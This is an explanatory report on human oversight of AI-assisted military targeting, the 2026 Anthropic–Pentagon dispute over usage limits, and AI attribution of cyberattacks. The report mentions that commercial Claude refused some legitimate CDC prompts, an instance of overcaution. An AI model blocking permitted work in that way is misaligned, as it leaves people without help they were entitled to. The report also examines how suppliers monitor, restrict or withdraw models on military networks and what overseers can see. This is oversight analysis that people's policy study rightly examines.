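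A rule that is hard to verify can still be useful, because military lawyers have to apply it when they review a new weapon. The CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers has no inspection system either. But a soldier's laser injury is evidence that someone may have broken the rule, whereas a destroyed building doesn't show whether a human approved the strike.

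## How much judgement do people exercise in AI-assisted targeting?

In the best-known cases, people had the authority to refuse a target but had very little time to judge it, or had the wrong information about it. Patriot missile crews in 2003 had about a minute to judge a target. Israeli intelligence officers told journalists that they spent about 20 seconds on each person their software had marked. In Minab, American commanders approved a strike on a school that their database still listed as a military site.

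The quality of the evidence varies a lot. Official inquiries into the Patriot incidents published their findings. The account of the Israeli system comes from anonymous officers, and the army disputes it. Most of what is known about Minab comes from officials who spoke anonymously about an investigation that the Pentagon has not released.

### Seven steps from finding to assessing

Armed forces name and divide the steps differently, but a planned strike usually goes through seven.

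| Step | Where AI can enter | What reaches the approver |
|---|---|---|
| **Find** a possible target | Searches images, intercepts and phone data | A location or a name |
| **Identify** it | Labels objects, merges database entries, ranks candidates | A label such as "naval barracks", perhaps without the age of the evidence |
| **Assess civilian harm** | Suggests a weapon, models the blast, estimates who is nearby | An expected number of civilian casualties |
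| **Review the law** | Summarises the file for a lawyer | Legal advice that relies on the same file |
| **Approve** | Orders the queue and displays the options | A summary of everything above |
| **Strike** | Guides the weapon | Live video, or very little if the weapon is a long-range missile |
| **Assess the result** | Compares images from before and after | A damage report, after the event |

In the war with Iran, the Pentagon used Maven in at least two of these steps. Senior officials said it helped identify the most important targets and choose weapons for them, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). Planners can do this by clicking, dragging and dropping in a single program. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* describes this as condensing hours or days of work into minutes. Maven also uses large language models such as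 Anthropic's Claude.

Pentagon officials stress that Maven does not select or remove targets by itself, according to *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), The Yeshiva World's summary of Bloomberg's reporting. Their statement is consistent with the report that Maven recommended the Minab site, because a program can rank a building first and leave the selection to an officer.

A mistake in the second step can survive all the later ones. Suppose the file describes a school as a barracks. The lawyer concludes that the army may attack a barracks. The specialist who estimates civilian harm assumes that the people inside are sailors. The commander then sees a lawful target, a low casualty estimate and several signatures, all of which depend on one wrong label. Somebody has to look at the building again to catch the error.

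### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. The version used in the 2003 invasion of Iraq had no modern AI, but its software classified objects in the sky, and it could fire with or without an operator's approval.

On 23 March, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. The software had classified the jet as a missile of the kind that homes in on radars. A human in the loop decided to fire, but the battery's crew had only about a minute and believed that they were the target. The UK Ministry of Defence's inquiry, published in 2004, found that the software's criteria for recognising such missiles were too broad, that the Tornado's friend-or-foe signal had probably failed, and that the battery lacked the communications links that would have given it a wider picture.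 The battery crew's training had concentrated on recognising threats and neglected false alarms.

A day later, the pilot of an American F-16 fired at what turned out to be a Patriot battery, after receiving a warning that a radar had locked on to the aircraft. Nobody was hurt. On 2 April, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White. Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) explains that the software was tracking a ballistic missile that did not exist. When officers ordered the launchers readied, the system was in automatic mode, so it fired. The crew were on the loop, and apparently did not realise that readying the launchers would let it fire.

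The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded in 2005 that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that crews had learned to trust the software. This made sense for the heavy missile attacks that Patriot was built to stop. In Iraq, however, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriots engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles. Even if the software mistook only one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would produce about four false alarms alongside nine correct warnings, so nearly a third of its missile warnings would be wrong. A crew that had only seen the system identify targets correctly in training would have no reason to expect this.

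Ramos, the former Ranger who opposes autonomous weapons in close ground combat, thinks they may work at high altitude or over open ocean, where there is little clutter and sensors can easily tell objects apart. But the Patriot incidents show that even aircraft can be hard to identify when most of those in the sky are friendly.

### Lavender and the 20-second check

In April 2024, *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* published an investigation by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham into Lavender, software that the Israeli army used in Gaza. Six intelligence officers told him that it scored people by how closely their data resembled that of known militants. At one point early in the war, it had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants.

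According to the officers, the army checked a sample of several hundred names, found Lavender was right about 90% of the time, and then allowed staff to adopt its lists without examining why it had marked each person. One officer recalled spending 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man, since the armed groups had no women in their ranks. He handled dozens a day and felt he added nothing except a stamp of approval. The officers also said the army accepted 15 to 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior militant.

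If this is accurate, the check was nominal review, and the only mistake it could catch was a woman wrongly identified as a male militant. For example, if a militant gave his phone to a relative and the software kept following the phone, an officer listening for a man's voice would notice the mistake if the relative was his sister, but not if it was his brother. If the 10% error rate held for all 37,000 people, about 3,700 of them were not militants by the army's own standard, and most of those were presumably men.

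The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is a militant. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people the army could attack. It said analysts must independently examine each target and confirm that an attack would comply with international law and the army's own restrictions.

Both sides agree that a system called Lavender exists and that it combines intelligence about people. They disagree about whether it marked people as militants and how carefully analysts checked the result. The six officers' accounts are detailed. The army's denial is also hard to reconcile with a public talk in 2023, in which a senior officer in Israel's signals intelligence unit described a machine-learning tool for finding suspected militants. The army cites a written rule, but that is not evidence that analysts followed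 it. However, six officers may not represent the whole army, and practice may have varied between units and over time.

### The school in Minab

The basic facts of the Minab strike are fairly well established. *Deadly US strike on Iran school may have been a war crime* (Yeung, 2026) reports that the UN mission counted 120 children and 26 teachers among the dead. In March, The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible. The US government has still not formally accepted this finding. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, testified only that the incident "correlated" with an American attack.

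American databases had listed the compound as a military site for years. Erfan, summarising Bloomberg's investigation, writes that walls and separate entrances seem to have cut the school off from the neighbouring base by 2017, and that a 2018 satellite image showed painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. An analyst noticed the changes in 2019, nearly seven years before the strike, but recorded them in a system not connected to the main intelligence database, and the people choosing targets didn't get the information. The Defense Intelligence Agency runs both the main database and its delayed replacement, according to The Decoder.

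Cohen reports in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that senior commanders bypassed database warnings that the intelligence on possible targets in Iran was badly out of date, and approved the strikes. Two sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war.

The military had also dismantled a check designed for this kind of mistake. A Pentagon programme launched in 2022 called for planners to map civilians' locations in real time and analyse the risks before an attack. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) describes how the Trump administration ended it in 2025. Central Command's civilian-harm team shrank from ten people to one, and no civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site.

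Accounts of AI's role in the school strike in Iran changed over time. In March, officials told The New York Times that investigators had examined whether AI was to blame and thought it unlikely. They suspected ordinary human error, according to Oman Observer's copy of the article, *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*. Former officials similarly told Semafor that the fault lay in data people had failed to keep current. By September, officials involved in the internal review were telling Bloomberg that overreliance on AI had contributed. Some Central Command staff had reportedly expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, and it did not. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

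These accounts are compatible. The wrong database entry came first and was a human failure. People then relied on software to detect the error, which the software apparently wasn't built to do. But if CNN's sources are right about the warnings, automation bias explains only part of what happened. Commanders who bypass a warning have decided that speed matters more, and better software might not have stopped them.

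The same mistake can happen without AI. In May 1999, NATO aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people, because American officials had mistaken it for a Yugoslav arms agency. The embassy had moved three years earlier, but the military's databases still listed it at the old address. Several people reviewed the target, and they checked it against those databases.

AI may have changed the scale of targeting. After Minab, the technology scholar Kevin Baker argued that some people had failed to update a database and others had built a system fast enough to make that failure deadly (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). Speed seems the most plausible way AI contributed. An outdated entry is harmless until somebody puts it on a target list, and a faster system gets through more entries in a day,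 leaving less time to question each one.

The UN investigators also focused on verification, concluding that American forces had deliberately aimed at the building without properly checking what it was, and that this went "beyond mere negligence". *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026), published on an antiwar site, quotes their finding that there are reasonable grounds to believe the attack was a war crime. That finding required only that the forces acted recklessly, so it doesn't depend on whether a person or a program first proposed the target.

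The last step of the cycle, damage assessment, seems to have failed too. Analysts normally assess a notable strike in three stages. Within a week, the first two had pointed to American responsibility. As of early July, nobody had ordered the third, in which analysts review all the relevant imagery and intelligence. CNN's sources said that Central Command had also let only a handful of officers see what investigators learned from interviews, although commanders who were still choosing targets in Iran could have used the information. But a US official said that an independent inquiry was meant to replace the third stage. Cooper said in May that the inquiry was "coming to an end".

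### How many minutes per target?

A rough estimate of the time available for review takes only a few numbers:

time per target = (reviewers × hours each works) / (targets × reviewers needed for each)

The US air campaign struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran in its first 24 hours. Central Command has not published how many people reviewed those targets. Emelia Probasco's *Building the Tech Coalition* (Georgetown University, 2024) describes how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven in exercises with a targeting team of about 20 people. The corps's published goal was to be able to make 1,000 good decisions about targets in an hour.

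| Reviewers | Workload | Time per target |
|---|---|---|
| 18th Airborne Corps: about 20 people | 1,000 decisions in an hour | 72 seconds |
| Central Command's one remaining civilian-harm specialist, on a 12-hour shift | 1,000 targets | 43 seconds |
| The earlier team of ten, on 12-hour shifts | 1,000 targets | 7 minutes |
| 42 people on 12-hour shifts | 1,000 targets | 30 minutes |

These figures are based on one reviewer looking at each target. If two people have to check each target separately, the time available for each check halves. The figures also treat all the review as happening on the day of the strike, which is too pessimistic for a planned campaign. The military had files on many Iranian sites long before the war, and planners could have vetted them over weeks or years. The benefit of earlier vetting depends on how recently someone looked at the site, and in this case it was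 smaller than it seems, because a file vetted in 2015 would have described the school as part of a base.

The table also suggests that the staff cuts can't be the whole explanation. Seven minutes is enough to open a recent satellite image and notice a playground, but not to work out who is in an unfamiliar building. To do that, ten specialists would have had to start earlier or concentrate on the targets most likely to have civilians nearby. A radar on an empty hilltop needs less attention than a walled compound in a town. If only one target in ten needed a full check, the same ten people would have had over an hour for each of those checks.

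Spending 20 seconds on each of Lavender's 37,000 names would take about 206 hours, or five to six weeks of ordinary work for one person. Spending half an hour on each would take 18,500 hours, or eleven weeks for twenty analysts on 12-hour shifts. An army that wants thousands of new targets within days therefore can't examine each one seriously unless it assigns hundreds of people to the task. Without them, it has to accept either fewer targets or weaker checks, and a rule that a human must approve each target doesn't determine which it chooses.

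More time helps only if reviewers use it to look at new evidence. An officer who spent an hour rereading the Minab file would probably have approved the strike with more confidence. According to Semafor, the human reviewers would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared current satellite photos with older ones.

### Who defers to the machine?

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, reports the largest experiment on how people respond to AI advice in a military setting. About 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, judged whether aircraft were friendly or hostile. They gave an answer, saw a suggestion from either a human analyst or an AI, and could then change their answer. The experimenters also varied how competent the adviser was said to be, and measured each person's knowledge of AI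 and experience with it.

People with the least background in AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little skill overestimate how much they have. Reliance also depended on how difficult the task was and how the adviser was described.

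This complicates armed forces' plans to give every officer a short course on AI. A few hours of instruction might take people from mild distrust to overconfidence and leave them there. But the experiment measured what people already knew and did not train anyone, so its results may reflect other differences between people who choose to learn about AI and those who don't. Still, it suggests that militaries should test reviewers after training rather than assume the course worked.

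In a smaller study, *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Colin Holbrook and colleagues simulated a drone mission. They first showed participants pictures of dead civilians so that they would take the task seriously. Participants then identified people in briefly shown images as enemies or civilians and decided whether to fire. After that, a robot agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants changed their minds more than half the time, and their accuracy fell from roughly 70% to roughly 50%.

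Neither experiment tested professional targeting staff. Unlike the volunteers, these staff have training, colleagues and legal duties, but also deadlines and superiors who want targets. They could therefore do better or worse, and the Patriot crews show that trained soldiers can also trust software too much.

### Approval, control and the case for more AI

On 16 September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) describes the concern that targeting could outpace people's ability to verify the information behind it. The three cases support the witnesses. The Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado, the Israeli officers and the commanders who approved the Minab strike could all have said no. The Patriot crew and the Israeli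 officers lacked information about the target that was independent of the system they were using, and the Minab commanders were unwilling to wait for it.

More AI could also protect civilians, because people misidentify targets too, sometimes when the machine is right. In 1988, the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly shown the aircraft climbing, but crew members under stress reported that it was descending towards them. An AI that flagged the discrepancy might have given the captain a reason to hold fire.

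Larry Lewis and Andrew Ilachinski, at the research organisation CNA, proposed several such tools in *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022). One would compare the images planners had used to estimate civilian harm with newer ones, and alert them if something had changed. This is close to what the Minab planners needed. It also suits software because comparing thousands of old and new images is dull work that people tend to skip, and a false alarm only means that someone has to look at the images.

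AI is not yet a dependable substitute for human analysts, though. Military Times cites figures published in 2024 in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. The software has surely improved since then, but recognising a tank is much easier than knowing what a building is for. The time AI saves protects civilians only if commanders use it to check targets, and in Iran they seem to have used much of it to strike more targets.

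Since the strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to Maven. It can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts work out whether a building has a military or civilian use. The military has also added more public information to the process and tightened its rules for refreshing old targets before a strike.

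These improvements are sensible and would probably have flagged the school. But they also give a hurried reviewer more reason to treat the absence of a warning as proof that somebody has checked. Some staff reportedly assumed before Minab that Maven would warn them about bad data, although it couldn't do so at the time. Maven also still can't correct the military's main intelligence database. If an analyst notices that a barracks has become a clinic, a person has to change the entry, which nobody did in 2019.

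## Can AI companies enforce limits on military use?

An AI company can forbid a military use in its contract, but it usually can't prevent that use once the armed forces run the model on their own network. In 2026 the Pentagon excluded Anthropic, which makes Claude, as a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop two such limits. Two federal courts have since disagreed about whether the exclusion was lawful. A presidential memorandum directs agencies to make sure that no supplier can switch off an AI system that troops depend on.

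### How a supplier can require a reviewer

Companies mostly rely on usage policies, which set out what customers may do. Anthropic's public usage policy that took effect in September 2025 treats legal guidance and decisions with legal implications as high-risk. When Claude gives advice or helps make a decision about a person in a high-risk field, "a qualified professional in that field" must review the result before it is final. The rule applies only to services offered to consumers, so it may not cover a law clerk who uses Claude to draft an order.

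OpenAI's October 2025 policy forbids customers from automating high-stakes decisions "without human review" in sensitive areas, including law, law enforcement and national security. It requires a licensed professional to be involved in tailored legal advice. For national security, it requires OpenAI's approval and a human reviewer, but the reviewer needs no particular qualification. Both companies' public policies prohibit weapons development, even if a human reviews the output.

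Military customers negotiate their own terms. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the most detailed public account of Anthropic's terms with the Pentagon. The Pentagon could use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or "lethal autonomous warfare".

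Of these terms, the second limit comes closest to requiring human review, but it covers only weapons that act without a person. Someone who approves a target in 20 seconds formally satisfies it. Officers approved the strike on the school in Minab, so it was not autonomous warfare in the ordinary sense. Even if Claude had helped to choose the target, which is not publicly known, the limit would probably not have applied.

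A supplier can also build restrictions into the product or stop supplying it. According to Lin's order, little of this works on the Pentagon's systems, which use a special version called Claude Gov.

| Tool | How it could support human review | On the Pentagon's systems |
|---|---|---|
| Usage policy or contract | Forbids acting on an output that nobody has checked | Binding on paper, but Anthropic can't see how the Pentagon uses the model |
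| Training | Teaches the model to refuse certain tasks | Can work, but the model can't tell whether a person will check its answer |
| Monitoring | Flags or blocks suspicious requests | Gives each prompt a risk score, but can't block anything, and Anthropic can't see the scores |
| Withdrawal | Ends the service after a breach | Anthropic can't shut down a model it has delivered, though it can decline to supply the next one |

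Refusals are the most direct of these tools, but they are crude, because a model that refuses every question about a dangerous disease also refuses the people whose job is to stop it. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic and its partners had to arrange access suited to the agency's work.

### How the dispute unfolded

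American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 Anthropic won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare.

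On 9 January 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. According to an account that the government did not dispute in court, Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the language. If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would treat Claude as a danger to national security. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without the limits, which would treat Claude as essential to national security.

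Amodei refused on 26 February. He accepted that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions, but wrote that some uses were "simply outside the bounds of what today's technology can safely and reliably do".

The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations, and barred military contractors from doing any business with it. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. A day later Emil Michael emailed Amodei to say they were "very close" to a deal. Michael was the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic and written the assessment that called it "hostile".

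The veto accusation rests partly on a December 2025 meeting. Michael told the court that Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. If that is right, the Pentagon's alarm is understandable, because commanders would not want to call a supplier during an attack. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage limits.

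### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two separate legal powers, as Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) explains.

| | Federal district court, California | Federal appeals court, Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| **Law at issue** | A defence procurement law aimed at sabotage by an "adversary" | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
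| **Early ruling** | 26 March: suspended the designation and the wider bans | 8 April: refused to suspend the designation |
| **Main ruling** | 27 August: designation and bans unlawful | 25 September: designation lawful, by two votes to one |

In California, Lin held that the procurement law concerns covert acts such as hiding malicious code, not open disagreement about contract terms. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. The government's explanation had changed during the case. On 17 March, Michael warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. Anthropic produced evidence that it couldn't, and a week later Michael's next statement dealt only with the risk that a future version might be sabotaged before delivery.

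The appeals court gave the Pentagon much more latitude. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority found "ample support" for the conclusion that keeping Claude in military systems posed a risk covered by the 2018 law. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* notes that in April the same judges had contrasted one company's financial losses with the danger of judges managing military procurement during a war.

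Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that two of the three judges at the May hearing dwelt on how unpredictable AI is, and one called it "a fundamental black box". That is a fair worry about any language model, but it doesn't explain why the Pentagon should exclude only Claude. In California, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other such models, so the only difference left was its distrust of Anthropic.

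On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary at key points when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. On 20 November, with no decision on the petition announced, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to a rehearing. For now, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its supply chain, but the California ruling blocks the government-wide ban and the boycott by contractors.

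### What other suppliers accepted

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. It also says it won't allow mass domestic surveillance or let its models direct autonomous weapons, but the contract text it published permits all lawful purposes. Under that text, the system will not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control.

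That clause's limits depend on what the policy requires, and Directive 3000.09 doesn't require a person to approve each attack. A loitering munition that had passed the Pentagon's senior review could apparently use the model without breaching the clause. OpenAI argues that the contract refers to the rules as they stood when it was signed, so a weaker directive would not loosen it. This is useful protection against later changes, but the rules were already flexible at signing.

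OpenAI relies more on technical control. It supplies its models only through the cloud, which makes them harder to use on a drone that has to work without a connection. It also runs its own safety filters and involves staff with security clearances in the work. In an internal memo, Amodei dismissed the reported safeguards as "safety theater", though his company competes with OpenAI and had just lost the customer.

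Other companies have accepted similar language. Axios reported in February that Elon Musk's xAI had agreed to "all lawful use" of its Grok models on classified systems. In April The Information reported that Google had signed a classified deal covering any lawful government purpose. The contract reportedly says that the AI should not be used for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. It also reportedly gives Google no right to veto lawful operational decisions, which would leave the company unable to enforce that limit.

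### What NSPM-11 changed

On 5 June, while both lawsuits were under way, Trump signed NSPM-11, the memorandum that also ordered the rewrite of Directive 3000.09. It requires agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can, without the government's knowledge and approval, block, disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system on which forces depend. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) presents this partly as a remedy for dependence on a single supplier.

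The memorandum also tells agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" at odds with its policies. This extends to subcontractors. According to the text the White House published, an agency head can grant an exception of up to a year, for instance for an urgent operation or for testing, and must report it to two presidential advisers within 30 days.

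It is unclear whether refusing an "any lawful use" clause would count as such conduct. On a literal reading, Anthropic already complied with the rule on disabling systems because it cannot access a model after delivery, and a contractual ban on autonomous warfare doesn't physically prevent anything. But the memorandum doesn't define a pattern of conduct, and an agency could treat repeated refusals as one. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects the memorandum's broad policies to become contract requirements (*National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, 2026), so suppliers may not learn what the memorandum means until they see new contract terms.

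The rule seems to most affect companies that keep technical control. A filter in OpenAI's cloud could block a request in the middle of an operation, which a usage policy cannot do. OpenAI can presumably keep its filters as long as the Pentagon approves them, but its ability to enforce limits would then depend on its customer's permission.

The rule makes sense because an army can't plan around software that a company might turn off during a battle. But it also prevents a supplier from disabling a faulty model on its own authority. If a supplier discovers that its newest model often labels ambulances as military trucks, it can only warn the Pentagon and offer a replacement. The military may keep using the model until officials act on the warning.

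### Who should set the limits?

The government's best argument is that AI companies lack democratic accountability. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can change the law or cut off funding, but neither voters nor soldiers choose the head of an AI company. A company that supplies most of the military's AI could shape policy through its terms of service, and its limits might be less humane than Anthropic's. People who welcome a supplier's veto on autonomous weapons might not accept one on, for example, defending a particular ally.

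Anthropic's case is strongest on reliability. A company that has trained and tested a model knows some of its failure modes better than the buyer does, and it would be strange to make a manufacturer sell a product for a purpose it considers unsafe. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude could not reliably conduct lethal autonomous warfare. Tests could settle whether this is true, and the limit should lapse if a later model passes them.

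The limit on surveillance is different because it rests on more than a technical concern. Anthropic worried that Claude might collect more about Americans than its users intended, but it also argued that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible. Better software wouldn't answer that second objection, which is a political judgement that Congress should settle, though a company can still decline to take part in the meantime.

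The two positions are compatible as long as there are several suppliers. The Pentagon can buy from someone else, and Anthropic offered to help it move to another system. Lin's ruling left the department free to switch, but she rejected punishing the company as well. However, one company's refusal doesn't protect anyone from autonomous weapons if a competitor agrees to that use.

### What a supplier can see on a classified network

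Even if the Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's limits in full, Anthropic would have had almost no way of knowing whether the military was following them. After Anthropic delivers the model to the department or a main contractor, it cannot read the prompts or change the software. The Pentagon and the cloud companies test each new version themselves, and Anthropic only responds to their feedback.

In practice, a supplier learns about misuse from a partner, a journalist or an official who chooses to mention it. A supplier that asks questions can also damage its relationship with the military. The Pentagon distrusted Anthropic partly because an executive had asked a contractor about Claude's part in a military operation. Amodei told the department before the ban that the company did not object to that use.

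OpenAI should be able to see more because its models run in a cloud where its own filters operate. But even a complete log of prompts wouldn't show whether an officer had checked the result, and neither would the target-selection records in the Senate committee's draft. A program that requests new coordinates every two seconds would look suspicious, but it might be running an exercise.

The evidence needed to tell whether the military has kept to a contract's terms is in its own targeting systems, which neither company controls. A contract could let a security-cleared inspector examine those systems and tell the company only whether the military had complied. This wouldn't give the company any power to disable or alter the model, so NSPM-11 doesn't appear to rule it out.

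## How well can AI identify who carried out a cyberattack?

AI can often match an attack to a hacking group it has learned about, especially when it chooses from a short list of suspects. In published tests, leading systems have named the right group in about a third to more than nine-tenths of cases, depending largely on how researchers set up the task. But naming a group is only part of attribution. A government that wants to respond usually also needs to know who belongs to the group and whether a state directed them, and malware rarely contains that information.

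### From traces to a state

Take the earlier example of malware that shuts down a hospital network. Investigators begin with traces, such as malicious files, login times and the addresses of the servers that controlled the malware. They look for similar traces in other intrusions and put the attacks that seem related into a *cluster*. If the cluster resembles the work of a group that analysts already track, they may attribute it to that group. Names such as APT28 and Lazarus Group are labels for a pattern of activity, and analysts can use one for years without knowing who the members are. (APT stands for "advanced persistent threat", a skilled and well-funded group that often works for a state.)

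| Step | Typical evidence | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|
| From traces to a cluster | Shared servers, code and techniques | Mostly pattern matching |
| From a cluster to a known group | Resemblance to earlier attacks, choice of victims | Pattern matching, plus a judgement about possible imitation |
| From a group to people | Payment records, account details, intercepted messages, informants | Police work or secret intelligence, helped by attackers' mistakes |
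| From people to a state | Orders, salaries, membership of a military unit | Secret intelligence, plus a political judgement about what counts as state direction |

Analysts often organise the early steps with the Diamond Model, which Sergio Caltagirone, Andrew Pendergast and Christopher Betz published in 2013. It describes each intrusion by four connected features: the adversary, their capabilities (such as malware), their infrastructure (such as servers) and the victim. Analysts use what they know about one feature to find another. For example, the malware on the hospital's computers contacts a server, whose records may reveal a second victim. AI can make these searches much faster. Analysts usually identify the adversary last, and sometimes they never identify them at all.

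Rid and Buchanan (2014), in *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, treat attribution as a way of reducing uncertainty rather than a technical problem that is either solvable or not. Their Q Model divides it into three levels: tactical (how the attack worked), operational (what kind of operation it was and what the attackers were capable of) and strategic (who was responsible and why). They write that "attribution is what states make of it", because the result depends partly on how much a government invests in the answer and what is at stake politically. Two governments examining the same malware can therefore reach different conclusions if only one of them has an informant.

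AI research covers the technical steps of attribution much better than the others. *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) divides attribution into seven tasks for language models, including linking an attack to a group, spotting reused servers and detecting false flags. None of the tasks involves identifying who ordered the attack.

Many defenders don't need to know who carried out an attack. The security practitioners Saha (2025) interviewed for *Advanced Persistent Threats* cared more about understanding attackers' techniques than about naming the group. A hospital mainly needs to know how the intruders got in and how to remove them, but a foreign ministry needs a name before it can accuse anyone.

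### How often does AI name the right group?

Most studies describe attacks using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that gives each technique a number. In *On Technique Identification and Threat-Actor Attribution using LLMs and Embedding Models*, Guru, Moss and Kochenderfer (2025) tested whether AI could extract these techniques from written reports and use them to identify the group responsible.

GPT-4 extracted the techniques poorly. On average, 39% of the techniques listed by either GPT-4 or human analysts appeared on both lists. The prompt also named the group the report was about, so GPT-4 may have added techniques from its training data rather than from the report.

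To attribute attacks, the researchers used a different method, which matched passages in 727 reports to definitions of attack techniques. The system then ranked 29 groups by how well they fitted each new report. The best version ranked the true group 7.55 on average, compared with 15 for random guessing. That could help an analyst decide which groups to investigate first, but it is far too weak to support an accusation.

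Hussain and Petrova (2026), in *Threat Actor Attribution Applying a Tactics–Techniques–Procedures Approach*, report a much higher score, 93.19%. They had ChatGPT extract techniques from reports on 783 incidents, checked the quotations it gave as evidence, and trained five standard algorithms to choose among ten groups. Always guessing the most common group would have been right about 22% of the time.

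From attack techniques alone, the best algorithm identified the right group 65.75% of the time. Adding the victim's country and industry raised the best score to 92.59%, and dropping the group with the fewest incidents raised it to 93.19%. Much of the accuracy therefore comes from knowing who usually attacks whom. This is useful, but it will mislead an analyst when a group chooses an unusual victim or a rival attacks the same kind of victim. On 50 further samples, five for each group, accuracy was 86%.

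The score may be too harsh in one respect. Three of the ten groups are Russian, and they account for just over half of the incidents. Mistaking one Russian group for another counts as an error, although a foreign ministry might care only that both work for Russia.

Language models do worse when they have to name the group themselves. For *AthenaBench*, Alam, Bhusal and colleagues (2025) took 100 public reports on attacks, had GPT-5 remove the attackers' names, and checked by hand for remaining giveaways. GPT-5 then named the right group in 39% of cases, GPT-4o in 35% and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 31%. GPT-5 scored 92% on a multiple-choice test of knowledge about cyber threats, so lack of general knowledge was probably not its main problem. Specialised training seems to help. In its developers' tests, *CyLens* (2025) identified 83.74% of attackers, compared with 40.31% for ChatGPT-4o.

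These models are now old, and current ones would probably score higher. Tests of 2026 models have focused on the earlier steps. Vasan, Benkraouda and colleagues (*A SoK for SoCs*, 2026) ran 49 malware samples on monitored computers, replayed five real attack campaigns, and gave the data to Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and GLM 5.2. The models separated malicious traces from harmless activity better than fixed rules did, but they found only a fraction of the malicious traces and struggled to tie every claim to the evidence.

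An analyst reviewing the AI's list can reject a false trace, but will not notice an omitted one without going back to the original data, and the omitted trace may be the one that points to a different group. Few analysts seem to rely on language models for this work yet. Vasan and colleagues surveyed 18 practitioners, three of whom used the models to turn attack data into intelligence that others could use.

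AI agents may take on more of the attribution process. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026) lists several that help with this, including one that consults threat-intelligence tools and writes a report on which family a piece of malware belongs to. It also describes CFA-Bench, which tests agents on controlled forensic cases.

### Why real investigations are harder

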